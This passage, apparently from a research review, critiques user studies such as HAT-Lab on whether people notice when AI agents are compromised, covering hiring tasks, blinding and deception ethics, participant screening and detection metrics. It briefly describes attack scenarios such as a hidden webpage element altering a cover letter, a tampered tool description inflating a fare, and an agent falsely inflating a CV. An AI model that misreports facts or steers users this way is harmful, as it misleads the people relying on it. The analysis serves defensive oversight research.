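The odd word may make an applicant look careless, but she can fix it in seconds. The inflated CV could lead an employer to hire a weaker candidate over a better one, who would never see the agent's report.

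The two tasks also require different kinds of attention. Participants can spot the oddly spelled word by reading the letter, but the false ranking may read perfectly well, and they have to open the CV to find out that it is wrong. The first task's detection rate therefore mainly reflects proofreading, while the second's reflects whether people check a claim against its source.

Even the proofreading measure is imperfect. Only one of the letters contains the odd word, and in the questionnaire participants report how many letters they reviewed in detail, but not which ones. So some participants may never have seen the word. Others could have taken it for a mistake, corrected it and reported nothing unusual.

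The warning that interrupted participants raised the share who noticed something in the letter task from 6.3% to 40%. This fits the idea that an odd word is easy to find on a second look, but the numbers are small. Li and colleagues report that 60 people received that warning. If a third of them wrote cover letters, 40% is eight of 20 people, and the true rate could be from about 19% to 64%.

### Choosing without a right answer

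*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition of a better candidate, who must have all of the other candidate's job-relevant qualifications and at least one more. If two candidates have identical relevant qualifications, neither is better. The definition doesn't rank two people who each have a relevant qualification the other lacks, which is probably the usual situation in hiring.

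Castleman and colleagues tested language models rather than people, but their way of producing CVs would suit a testbed. They start with a CV that exactly meets the requirements of a real job advertisement. They remove some required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or add some of the employer's preferred ones to make a stronger one. To make two equal candidates, they reword the CV and change only details that shouldn't matter, such as the name. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better candidate in 96% of unequal pairs, so even an agent that hasn't been tampered with sometimes recommends the wrong person.

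These CVs still need checking. In a manual review of 80 pairs, the researchers found four with minor errors, including cases where a skill had changed only in the CV's summary. A participant in a security study could report such an inconsistency and miss the planted fault.

An invented example shows how researchers might use the definition. Three people apply for a job that requires mathematics, programming and management. The scoring sheet gives one point for each year of experience in each area, up to five:

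| Candidate | Mathematics | Programming | Management | True total | Total the agent reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amara | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Chloe | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The compromised agent reports that Chloe has five years of mathematics instead of two, which puts her first. Amara and Ben have the same total, and an employer who values programming could reasonably prefer Ben. But nobody who accepts these three criteria has a good reason to choose Chloe, because Amara and Ben both equal or beat her on every one. The researchers can therefore count choosing Chloe as an error without deciding whether Amara or Ben is the better candidate.

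A hiring study needs to record both whom participants choose and whether they notice the fault, because they can avoid the wrong choice without noticing anything. For example, a participant who mainly wants a programmer may choose Ben while believing everything the agent said about Chloe. HAT-Lab's main measures cover whether people noticed something but not whom they chose.

Researchers who want a single right answer could give Amara two more years of programming experience, which would raise her total to 11 and make her at least as good as both rivals on every criterion. Chloe's false total of 10 would no longer be the highest, so the agent would have to exaggerate her experience in a second area, which would probably be easier to notice. Making one candidate clearly best can therefore make the fault more obvious than a real attacker would make it.

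Another solution is to make the candidates equal and measure how far the agent's advice shifts people's choices. Suppose only Amara and Ben apply. With neutral advice, 50 of 100 participants choose Ben. When the agent recommends him for no good reason, 80 of 100 do. The recommendation has shifted about 30 choices, but researchers can't tell which ones, and no participant has made a bad choice because the candidates are equal.

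If Chloe applies too, a group working without an agent, like the one in Oh and colleagues' coding experiment, would show how many people choose her unaided. Ideally, a study would include both comparisons, since people may read CVs less carefully whenever they have advice, even if it favours nobody.

### An experiment with equally qualified candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) used equally qualified candidates to study racial bias. The analysis covers 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified.

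ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and 40 other people rated them. For each of 16 occupations, the researchers kept the four histories with the most similar ratings, then added names and association memberships to signal race. They told participants the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and made decisions more efficient.

Each participant made a first decision without advice and then three with simulated AI recommendations. The neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. The severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the moderately biased advice, the researchers measured the racial preferences of three real language models and either copied or reversed them. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose two White candidates and one non-White candidate:

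| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favours non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

The advice had a large effect in both directions. The neutral condition is a better baseline than the decision without advice, because that decision always came first and practice could have affected the later ones.

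The qualified candidates were about equally good, so these figures don't show that people would accept a worse one. A participant with four minutes and no strong preference could sensibly use the AI to break the tie. The harm comes from repeating that choice across many vacancies, and an employer looking at one vacancy may be unable to see the pattern. An attacker who wanted to favour a group rather than one person could exploit this.

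The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so his inclusion did not test whether people accept bad advice. Participants still chose him in 345 of 2,300 decisions (15%), which Wilson and colleagues excluded as failures of attention. A study of compromised agents should have the agent recommend him and compare how often people choose him with and without that recommendation.

The researchers also discarded 429 decisions from the first wave of participants because the simulated AI had recommended candidates in the wrong proportions. Even scripted advice therefore needs checking before a study starts.

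Thinking the advice was poor did not reliably protect participants from its influence. Among those who thought so, advice severely biased towards non-White candidates lowered the chance of choosing a White majority for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points, compared with no advice. In the same exploratory analysis, hiring experience did not help to predict people's choices. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the hiring task seemed to make choices less stereotypical, by about 13 points in some comparisons, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

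### An interview that always ends in rejection

All these tasks except the cover letter put the participant on the employer's side, although a rejected candidate may suffer most from a compromised hiring agent. *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) studied the applicant's experience. Its 215 participants applied for an imaginary customer-support job and spoke for about three minutes with a lifelike AI interviewer on a simulated video call. A language model produced the interviewer's replies live and could ask follow-up questions. Every participant then watched a recorded video in which the same interviewer rejected them.

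The researchers varied whether the interviewer's apparent race and sex matched the participant's. Trust was high in every group, at about 5.5 out of 7, but participants gave these ratings before the rejection. Afterwards, people whose interviewer was of a different race agreed slightly more than those with a same-race interviewer that their ethnicity had affected how they were treated (2.19 against 1.82 out of 5). Participants rated the fairness of the outcome at about 2.9 when both race and sex matched or neither did, and about 2.6 when only one matched. These differences are small and could partly reflect the particular faces used, since the study had only one for each combination of race and sex.

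The participants' comments are more useful for designing a testbed. The researchers had fixed the rejection in advance, as they explained in the debriefing, yet one participant considered it fair because of their own lack of experience. Another was surprised because the interviewer had praised their answers. As the second comment shows, a live conversation can contradict a scripted ending and make participants suspicious for the wrong reason. Researchers could avoid this by telling the interviewer not to evaluate answers.

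Lau and colleagues studied how fair the process felt, so they didn't need to give applicants a way to check the decision. A study of compromised agents would need to, because an applicant who sees neither the scoring nor the other candidates can't tell a manipulated rejection from an honest one. The researchers could show her a transcript and a scoring sheet on which the agent has falsely recorded that she gave no example of helping somebody, so that she could find the error and challenge the decision. Her reaction might still differ from a real applicant's because no job would be at stake, a limitation Lau and colleagues acknowledge in their own study.

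### Recruiters on a real platform

Professional recruiters can do more than accept or reject a short list. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. The recruiter could examine or skip the list, and could also search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The platform hid candidates' names, photos and gender.

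The researchers measured gender balance with a ratio:

*parity ratio = share of available women selected ÷ share of available men selected*

A ratio of 1 means that women and men were equally likely to be selected. The table shows the average ratios:

| Who selected the candidates | Parity ratio |
|---|---:|
| The AI alone (its highest-ranked candidates) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
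| Recruiters who examined the AI's list | 0.85 |

Recruiters who examined the list did not simply reproduce its imbalance. The ratio was 0.79 among candidates they contacted from the list and 0.88 among those they later found through their own searches. This looks very different from Wilson and colleagues' experiment, in which people's choices closely followed the AI's. One likely reason is that the recruiters had far more freedom. They contacted an average of 23 people per job, so they could accept some of the AI's suggestions and still add their own candidates. Hiding names and photos may also have helped.

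The comparison doesn't prove that seeing the AI's list made recruiters fairer. Recruiters chose when to look at it, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start. The size of the advantage is also unclear, because the paper reports a difference of 0.063 but its averages differ by 0.041. The ratio covers all available CVs rather than only those of qualified candidates, so part of the imbalance could reflect the kinds of jobs on the platform. Jobindex also doesn't know who was eventually hired.

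Nobody is known to have tampered with the recommendations, so the data can't show how often recruiters would catch an inflated CV. However, they suggest that HAT-Lab's CV task leaves out important parts of the job. A fraudulent candidate takes one place on a list of 23 people and may do little harm until a later stage. Recruiters also get some feedback, since about 29% of the candidates they contacted replied to say whether the job interested them.

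A more realistic task would give participants a searchable collection of perhaps 40 CVs and an optional list of recommendations. They would choose ten people to contact and then one to hire. Among the recruiters who examined the AI's list, the parity ratio rose from 0.73 for candidates they saw in search results to 0.78 for those whose details they opened and 0.85 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer scrutiny at each step. A task with several stages could test whether closer scrutiny also helps participants spot an inflated CV, or whether passing the first selection makes a candidate seem more credible.

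## Recruiting participants and hiding the purpose

A participant who knows that one CV contains hidden instructions will search every file for them, which few employers would do. Researchers therefore don't tell participants that a study is about security, a practice called blinding. Real attacks come without warning, but a testbed that doesn't use blinding measures how well people find a fault they expect.

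Researchers can hide a study's purpose by withholding information or by giving false information. *Use of debriefing in the consent process*, guidance from the American university UMBC, calls the first "incomplete disclosure" and the second "deception". Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues used incomplete disclosure in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025). They built chatbots that tried to extract personal details, but told participants only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot.

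Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) deceived their participants in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*. They told 15 people that they were evaluating the usefulness of a new cybersecurity chatbot. Each participant played a new employee setting up a work laptop and had to produce a finished piece of work for each task, such as a new password or a configured firewall. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks and bad advice on the last two, for example that a password should have three or four characters. After each task, participants answered a few questions. One of these, about the clarity of the instructions, was there mainly to support the cover story. The researchers revealed the deception after the last questionnaire, by which time eight people had followed all the bad advice and four had followed some of it.

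Every task was about security settings, so the study didn't have to hide its topic. Participants only had to believe that the chatbot was there to help. Nobody reported suspecting otherwise, but the closing questions didn't cover what participants thought the study was for.

The wording of the tasks is a bigger problem. All five ended with an instruction to do something "based on the advice" of the chatbot, so a person who disabled the screen lock may have been obeying the researchers. HAT-Lab handles this better by giving participants a goal, such as selecting the most qualified candidate, and letting them decide how far to rely on the agent.

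HAT-Lab's blinding has two other weaknesses. First, every participant got one of its three security warnings. Only 24% of people who got the single opening notice said they had noticed it, but without a group that got no warning, nobody can tell how much it alerted them. Second, the tutorial encouraged a "task-oriented mindset", which could make people less alert. Li and colleagues report "task-focused tunneling", or concentrating on the job at the expense of security, as the main reason people missed the attacks, but the tutorial may have caused some of it.

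### Who took part in HAT-Lab

Li and colleagues recruited through Prolific and paid €9 an hour, or about €6 for a 40-minute session. Participants had to be adults, speak fluent English, use a desktop or laptop, and have had at least 98% of their earlier Prolific submissions approved. The initial dataset had 329 people, and the researchers kept 303 after removing nine who finished in under 20 minutes, seven who didn't follow instructions and ten who gave poor, nonsensical or pasted answers.

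Of these 303 people, 70% were under 35, 89% had a degree and about half used language models every day. Selecting people with a 98% approval record probably also favours those who do what a task card asks and don't delay the job by raising doubts. A company's staff would include more people who question the software's output.

The table shows which tasks made up each block:

| Block | Tasks |
|---|---|
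| 1 | Cover letters, choosing a candidate, transport |
| 2 | Medical report, software library, code review |
| 3 | Appointment and flight, email, web search |

Li and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how they assigned blocks. They say they did it at random, but also that they gave the second block to people with relevant backgrounds. They describe technical experience as "required" in one sentence and "strongly recommended" in the next.

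The published results suggest that the matching was loose. Among participants who weren't technical professionals, 8.1% noticed the fault in the software library task and 13.5% noticed the one in the code review. Both tasks are in the same block, and the smallest group that can produce both percentages is 37 people, with three noticing the first fault and five the second. The whole study had only 24 healthcare workers, so at least 13 people in this group had neither a technical nor a healthcare job, though some may have had coding experience from elsewhere.

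The method of allocation affects Li and colleagues' comparison of professionals with everyone else. Suppose that all participants notice 4% of faults in the specialist block and 12% in the other two. If professionals do 60% of their tasks in the specialist block and other people do 20% of theirs there, professionals will notice 7.2% of faults overall and the others 10.4%. Li and colleagues report a similar gap under the weakest warning, 6.8% for professionals and 9.6% for the others, and call it an "Expert's Paradox". Professionals also noticed less within the two code tasks, which a different mix of tasks can't explain. But if only 37 other people did those tasks, the 8.1% who noticed the false package were three people, compared with none of the professionals.

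The design would be cleaner if the researchers asked about occupation first. They could then assign professionals at random to any of the three blocks and everyone else to one of the two everyday blocks. Comparing professionals across the three blocks would show the effect of the tasks, and comparing both groups on the everyday blocks would show the effect of expertise.

### Questions that give the purpose away

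Before the first task, HAT-Lab participants answer survey questions about how often they double-check AI output, whether they have had problems with it, and how confident they are that they can spot errors or unexpected behaviour. A participant who has just claimed to check everything may well check more than usual for the next half hour.

Zhan and colleagues avoided this by asking about privacy and security attitudes after the conversation with the chatbot. *From Delegation to Action Approval* likewise asked about participants' backgrounds near the end, because personal questions at the start can influence later answers. But if HAT-Lab moved its survey to the end, three tasks with a compromised agent could change how much participants say they trust AI. Researchers could ask these questions a week before the tasks, in what looks like a separate survey. They could also give the survey to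 a random half of participants before the tasks and to the other half afterwards, to test whether taking it first affects noticing.

The questionnaires about individual tasks are a more serious concern. The published example, for the cover letter task, has eight questions. The first five ask how many letters the participant reviewed, whether the letters met expectations, what the participant relied on, how much they trusted the letters and how stressed they felt. The sixth asks whether anything seemed unusual, and the seventh asks for a description. The eighth states that an invisible element in a webpage had manipulated one of the letters, and asks how severe such a problem would be.

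What participants knew therefore depends on when they filled in these forms:

| Timing | Knowledge during later tasks | Knowledge when asked about noticing |
|---|---|---|
| A full form after each task | Earlier tasks contained manipulation | The same |
| All forms after the last task, one complete form at a time | None | From the second form onwards, earlier tasks contained manipulation |
| All questions about noticing first, all disclosures afterwards | None | None |

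Li and colleagues describe asking the questions about noticing after all the tasks, which would rule out the first arrangement. But they also call these measures "in-situ" and list their timing as "during task", and a question about stress makes most sense immediately after the work. The order isn't clear from the procedure or the sample form. Even if every form came at the end, a participant could have read about the manipulated cover letter before answering whether anything had seemed unusual about the job candidates.

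The paper lists cover letters first in their block and transport third. Under the weakest warning, 6.3% of people noticed something in the cover letters and 7.9% in the transport task. Both percentages fit a group of 63, which would make them four and five people. A larger rise would be likely if participants did the tasks in the listed order and read a disclosure after each one, so the small difference is weak evidence against that procedure. But the paper doesn't give the order of tasks within a block, and the transport task may have contained nothing to notice.

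Any such leak would probably raise the rate of noticing, so it doesn't undermine the finding that most people noticed nothing. For example, an overall rate of 8.6% could combine 5% on the first task with 10.4% on the next two. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because any suspicion raised by the first two scenarios would increase noticing in one that always came third.

Researchers can deal with this by varying the order. Lit and colleagues used a Latin square, a set of sequences in which every task appears once in every position, but their five sequences all followed the same cycle. Bad advice about encryption came either first or straight after bad advice about firewalls, and never after bad advice about passwords. If the firewall advice made people suspicious, this would affect only the results of the encryption task. Bad advice also always came in the last two tasks, so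 an apparent loss of trust could partly be tiredness. A HAT-Lab block has only three tasks, which can come in six orders. Li and colleagues had about 100 people per block, so they could have used all six orders with roughly 17 people in each.

The disclosure problem is easy to fix. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) interviewed people who had talked to a chatbot with hidden conversational strategies, and revealed those strategies in stages to record participants' own explanations before disclosure could change them. An online testbed could save participants' answers about what they noticed in all three tasks, disable the back button, and only then reveal the faults.

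### Careless and automated participants

Online samples can include people who click through at random, people who take part several times, and software that fills in the forms. The survey of coding-agent users in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which paid $6 for a valid response, attracted all three. Its researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. They first removed 38 incomplete submissions, 27 that failed attention checks, 43 duplicates and nine with other problems. Five more identified themselves as bots or language models when the form asked whether a human or an automated agent was completing it. There may have been others, since software can answer "human".

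The researchers removed far more responses for being completed too quickly. They had planned to exclude anyone who took less than 12 minutes, half the typical time in their pilot. They then saw that completion times among people recruited through social media and referrals fell into two clusters. Using a statistical model, they estimated the boundary at 13.2 minutes, and they excluded 251 responses that took less than 13. Automated checks and a language model then flagged 38 of the remaining responses for people to read. The researchers removed seven of these, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

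All 251 of the fast responses came from social media and referrals. Prolific samples lost much less to screening:

| Study | Recruitment | Before screening | Kept |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| HAT-Lab | Prolific | 329 | 303 (92%) |
| Zhan and colleagues | Prolific | 600 | 502 (84%) |
| *From Delegation to Action Approval* | Prolific | 91 | 79 (87%) |
| *From Delegation to Action Approval* | Social media and referrals | 492 | 124 (25%) |

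Exclusion rules differed between studies, so keeping a high share of participants could mean that the participants were good or that the screening was lenient. HAT-Lab's published rules cover pasted answers but include no specific test for automation. If a participant let an AI agent complete the session, the study would be testing whether one AI system notices another's fault. HAT-Lab's log of clicks and times could help identify such sessions, for instance when someone submits a long, polished message a second after opening a document.

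Screening is harder in a testbed than in a survey because researchers also want to measure carelessness. The nine people who rushed through HAT-Lab may have only wanted the payment, or they may have trusted the agent completely and moved on, as a busy employee would. In the second case, removing them makes users look more vigilant than they are. Zhan and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they dropped 30 people for interacting too little with the chatbot.

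The exclusions have little effect on HAT-Lab's result. If all 26 excluded people had stayed, noticed nothing and been spread evenly across the warning groups (whose sizes the paper reports inconsistently), the rate would have fallen from 8.6% to about 7.9%. A study that discards half its sample could be badly wrong. The safest course is to set the exclusion rules before recruiting, use attention checks unrelated to the agent's work, and publish the results with and without the excluded people.

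### Is it acceptable to deceive participants?

Consent normally depends on knowing what one is agreeing to. The Government of Canada's *TCPS 2 (2022)*, the national policy on research ethics, says people should take part voluntarily and understand a study's purpose and risks as fully as reasonably possible. According to Athabasca University's *Principle E*, the serious difficulty with deception is that participants might have refused had they known the truth. Deception may also make research harder for others, because someone who has met one rigged agent on Prolific may look for a trick in every later study, including honest ones.

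The argument for hiding a study's purpose is that a fully informed participant cannot show how an unsuspecting user behaves. Ethics guidance accepts this argument under certain conditions. According to JIBC's *Free and Informed Consent*, which restates the Canadian rules, the risk must be minimal, the change to normal consent must be unlikely to harm participants' welfare, and the research must be impossible or impracticable with full prior consent. The American Psychological Association's standard, which Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* reproduces, also requires the research to have significant value and forbids deceiving people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

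HAT-Lab's concealment seems justified on these terms. Its patients, candidates and travellers are fictional, and missing a planted fault does participants no harm beyond perhaps some embarrassment. But the argument from necessity only supports hiding the fault, and doesn't automatically justify a false cover story. The consent form in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, is more honest. It states that the researchers will not describe all the details at the start, in order to keep the results valid. That statement could make some participants wary, which researchers could test by showing it to a random half of them. Unless it changed behaviour a lot, it would be better than a lie.

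William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* adds that the hidden part of a study must not raise the risks beyond what fully informed people would accept. Researchers could check this by describing the whole experiment to a separate group on Prolific and asking whether they would take part.

Privacy is probably the largest practical risk. Zhan and colleagues kept participants' conversations on their university's computers but found them very difficult to anonymise, because a career history can identify someone even without a name. HAT-Lab's chat window creates a similar risk, especially in the cover-letter task, where participants might paste in their own CVs. Giving them an invented biography, like John Doe's in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, would reduce this risk.

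After the session, researchers owe participants a debriefing. Under Northern Illinois University's *research deception guidelines*, it should explain the real nature of the study, the extent of the deception and the reasons for it, correct any misconceptions, and let participants withdraw their data. The chance to withdraw data partly makes up for the consent they couldn't properly give beforehand. Lit and colleagues presented the real consent form at this point, and anyone who declined would have had their data deleted and still received the full $45. Li and colleagues told participants at the start that they could withdraw at any time without penalty, and debriefed everyone at the end. Their ethics statement doesn't mention an offer to delete data after the debriefing, when participants first know what they agreed to.

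Letting people withdraw can bias the results, since those who missed every fault may be the most embarrassed and the most likely to withdraw. Researchers should accept this risk and report how many people withdrew.

A debriefing also has to correct any false beliefs that participants formed because of the deception. Lit and colleagues gave a presentation on correct security practice, since some participants might otherwise have left believing that three-letter passwords were acceptable. In HAT-Lab, a teacher commented that they used to think AI needed double or triple checking, "but this was just fine". A single sentence about manipulation within a question about severity is unlikely to correct that impression. Asking participants to explain what the agent had done, after the full debriefing, would show whether they had understood.

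Screen recordings need separate consent. The *APA Code of Ethics* for psychologists, reproduced by LibreTexts, generally requires consent before recording people's voices or images, but lets researchers who use deception obtain it during the debriefing. HAT-Lab made screen sharing optional, disclosed it in the consent form and paid people the same if they declined. Even so, participants who agreed expected to be recorded doing ordinary office work, and the recording showed them overlooking an attack. Researchers should ask for consent again once participants know about the attack, and should record only the browser tab that contains the study, because a full screen can show private messages.

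## Measuring whether people notice

A participant in HAT-Lab's travel task might feel that $34 is a lot for a MetroHail ride. She might then work out that the agent has overstated the fare, look for MetroHail's own price, and book the cheaper ride. These are four different outcomes, and studies that report how many people "noticed" a fault usually measure only one or two.

| Outcome | In the travel task | How researchers can record it | HAT-Lab's published rates |
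|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing something odd | "That fare seems high" | A question or a report button | 8.6% to 25.0%, depending on the warning |
| Naming the fault | "The agent overstated MetroHail's fare" | An open question, graded afterwards | 2.7% with the weakest warning, 17.2% with the strongest |
| Acting on it | She looks for another price or challenges the agent | The log of clicks and messages | None |
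| Preventing the harm | She books MetroHail | The final booking | None |

People can reach the later outcomes without the earlier ones, or stop partway. Somebody who dislikes QuickRide will book MetroHail without suspecting anything. One developer in the poisoned-assistant experiment apparently recognised a weak encryption key and submitted it anyway. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise separates monitoring a system from intervening in it.

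Li and colleagues measured the first two outcomes with a questionnaire. Participants who answered "Yes" or "Unsure" to the question about anything unusual counted as perceiving a risk. To count as identifying the attack, they also had to describe its mechanism correctly. That standard is demanding in the travel task, where the mechanism is a tampered tool description that users never see. Someone could spot the false fare and book the right ride, yet not count as identifying the attack. It would be fairer to grade what participants say is wrong separately from how they think it happened. Li and colleagues also don't explain how they graded the answers, or whether a second person checked the grading.

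If researchers ask afterwards, participants may have forgotten a brief doubt or talked themselves out of it. A button for reporting any problem with the agent's answer would let them record doubts as they arise. Many chatbots already have one, so it wouldn't give away the purpose of the study.

### What HAT-Lab's percentages count

According to the paper's abstract, only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks. That figure comes from the group that saw a single notice at the start, which had 183 people according to the paper's tables. But no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, since 15 would be 8.2% and 16 would be 8.7%. Each person did three tasks, which makes 549 encounters, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. The other published rates fit the same reading:

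| Warning | People | Encounters | Encounters in which people noticed something |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One notice at the start | 183 | 549 | 47 (8.6%) |
| Reminder with every response | 60 | 180 | 36 (20.0%) |
| Dialog that interrupts | 60 | 180 | 45 (25.0%) |
| All | 303 | 909 | 128 (14.1%) |

So 8.6% is the share of attacks that people noticed, which is different from the share of people who noticed at least one. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed at least one fault. In the group with the single notice, the 47 reports must have come from between 16 and 47 people, or 9% to 26% of the group.

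Most participants still went through three attacks without reporting anything, so the main finding holds. The relevant figure depends on the attack. For one person facing one compromised agent, it is the rate per encounter. If the same attack reaches ten employees and each has an independent 8.6% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 59%.

The paper also gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. Its text describes balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 produced by random assignment, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60. The percentages support the tables, because no count out of 103 people or their 309 encounters rounds to 20.0%, and no count out of 99 people or their 297 encounters rounds to 25.0%. But random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce a split as uneven as 183, 60 and 60. Li and colleagues may have chosen to give more people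 the weakest warning, or may have run part of the study with that warning alone. If they ran the groups at different times, the groups could differ in more than the warning they saw.

Li and colleagues also look for traits that distinguish the people who noticed, and conclude that a sceptical "security mindset" protects them. The evidence for this is mixed. People who noticed at least one fault had started with slightly lower trust in AI than the others (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5). But in the analysis of individual factors, people with low and high initial trust noticed at almost the same rate (8.2% and 8.3%).

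The strongest factors in that analysis were trust in the agent's output and whether the output met expectations. People with low trust in the output noticed 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for people with higher trust. But participants gave these ratings after the task. Someone who has just found a German word in a cover letter will trust the letter less, so low trust may be a result of noticing rather than a cause.

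Relying on personal judgement seems to help more than Li and colleagues' comparison indicates. They compare the 19.6% rate among people who relied on it with the 14.1% rate for everybody, which includes those same people. The counts imply that people noticed a fault in 66 of 336 encounters when they relied mainly on their own judgement and in 62 of 573 (10.8%) when they didn't. Again, people answered after the task, and noticing a fault could have made them say they had used their judgement.

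### Do experts notice less?

Li and colleagues' "Expert's Paradox" rests on small counts. With the single notice, IT and technical professionals noticed something in 14 of 207 encounters (6.8%) and other people in 33 of 342 (9.6%). A test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.24, so a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if both groups were equally likely to notice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.5 percentage points lower for professionals to 1.7 points higher. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats three answers from one person as if they came from three people.

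The gap went in the same direction under the other two warnings. Across all three warnings, the totals were 44 of 357 encounters for professionals (12.3%) and 84 of 552 for everyone else (15.2%), with a p-value of about 0.22. A small disadvantage is possible, but the data don't establish one, and the two groups also did a different mix of tasks.

The result for education is statistically stronger. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for those with less education (p = 0.003). Li and colleagues take this as further support for the paradox. But people can have a graduate degree without being experts in reviewing code. Education was also one of ten factors they tested, and they again apparently counted encounters as if each involved a different person.

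Both results also have a less alarming explanation. Experienced users may have seen agents invent package names and write awkward sentences so often that they no longer consider this "unusual". They would then answer "no" more often, with or without an attack.

Dissanayake and colleagues graded the code itself instead of asking people what they had noticed, and found that programming skill helped. Their groups were small and the faults they studied did not come from an attacker, so the two studies don't strictly conflict. But it is too early to tell companies that their technical staff are the weak point.

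### What the warnings changed

The dialog that interrupted people did better than the single notice by about 16 percentage points. Even on the very cautious assumption that each person's three answers were copies of one another, so that the study effectively had a third as many observations, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5 to 28 points. Li and colleagues also rank the dialog above the small reminder, but chance could easily produce that difference of 45 encounters against 36.

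They give detailed results for four of the nine tasks:

| Task | One notice at the start | Dialog that interrupts | Probable count with the dialog |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% | 10 of 20 |
| Cover letters | 6.3% | 40% | 8 of 20 |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% | 3 of 20 |
| Transport | 7.9% | 15% | 3 of 20 |

With three people out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The dialog may have had no effect in the email and transport tasks, or it may have tripled the rate. It more clearly helped in the other two tasks, though the true rate for web search could still be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

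The dialog also affects what the questionnaire measures. A window that stops your work because the agent's output looks suspicious is itself unusual, so some participants may have answered "yes" because of the window, without finding anything wrong in the agent's work. The window may also have given them clues about what to write. In encounters where people noticed something, they correctly identified the attack in 31 of 45 with the dialog (69%), compared with 15 of 47 with the single notice (32%).

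In three-quarters of encounters, people got a warning at exactly the right moment but later said that nothing had seemed unusual. Perhaps they closed it automatically, like a cookie notice, or checked and found no evidence of a problem. The log should show how long each dialog stayed open and what the participant looked at next, which would help considerably to distinguish these explanations.

Warnings that don't work may do harm. Participants who missed the attacks often said their trust in AI had increased, and Li and colleagues report that this was more pronounced with the reminder and the dialog. One participant wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". If this holds outside the study, adding warnings to a product could leave users relying more on the agent while still missing most attacks.

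### Why a study needs clean trials

HAT-Lab reports no trials with an uncompromised agent, so a participant who answered "yes" every time, out of general suspicion or because the agent wrote badly, would have had a perfect score. Its results therefore can't show whether people can tell a compromised agent from an uncompromised one.

Signal detection theory gives a way to combine the two kinds of trial. Psychologists developed it to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory separates how well someone can tell the two cases apart, called sensitivity, from how much evidence they want before they report a problem, called the criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

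*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

Here d′ ("d-prime") is the sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 25% becomes −0.67 and 5% becomes −1.64. A d′ of zero means people report a problem equally often whether or not there is one. A higher c means they are more reluctant to report.

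Imagine two groups that each report 25% of the planted faults:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 25% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.16 |
| Group B | 25% | 20% | 0.17 | 0.76 |

A study without clean trials would give the two groups the same score, even though Group B can barely distinguish a compromised agent from a sound one and would waste much of its time chasing problems that don't exist. The Python programmers who rejected 49% of incorrect assertions and about 26% of correct ones had a d′ of roughly 0.6, which is between the two groups' values.

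HAT-Lab's comparison of warnings has the same uncertainty. If 2% of people would have reported a problem in a clean trial under either warning, the dialog doubled sensitivity, from 0.69 to 1.38. If the dialog also raised false alarms from 2% to 10%, sensitivity with it would have been 0.61, slightly lower than without it. People would then have become more suspicious but no better at telling faulty trials from clean ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, describes two similar possibilities for long explanations of an AI's work. They could make errors harder to tell from correct answers, or they could make the overseer reject more answers of both kinds.

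HAT-Lab's warning dialog appeared only when the agent had gone wrong, so people who trusted it would have been right every time. Real detectors sometimes give false alarms, so a study should also show the dialog in some clean trials and leave it out of some faulty ones. Researchers could then see whether people check what a warning points to or merely obey it.

Clean trials shouldn't be too easy, either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors, because a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. In the travel task, MetroHail could really charge $34 on the day of a big concert, and its fare page could confirm the price. A participant who checks the page would accept the agent's answer, while one who distrusts any high number would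 raise a false alarm.

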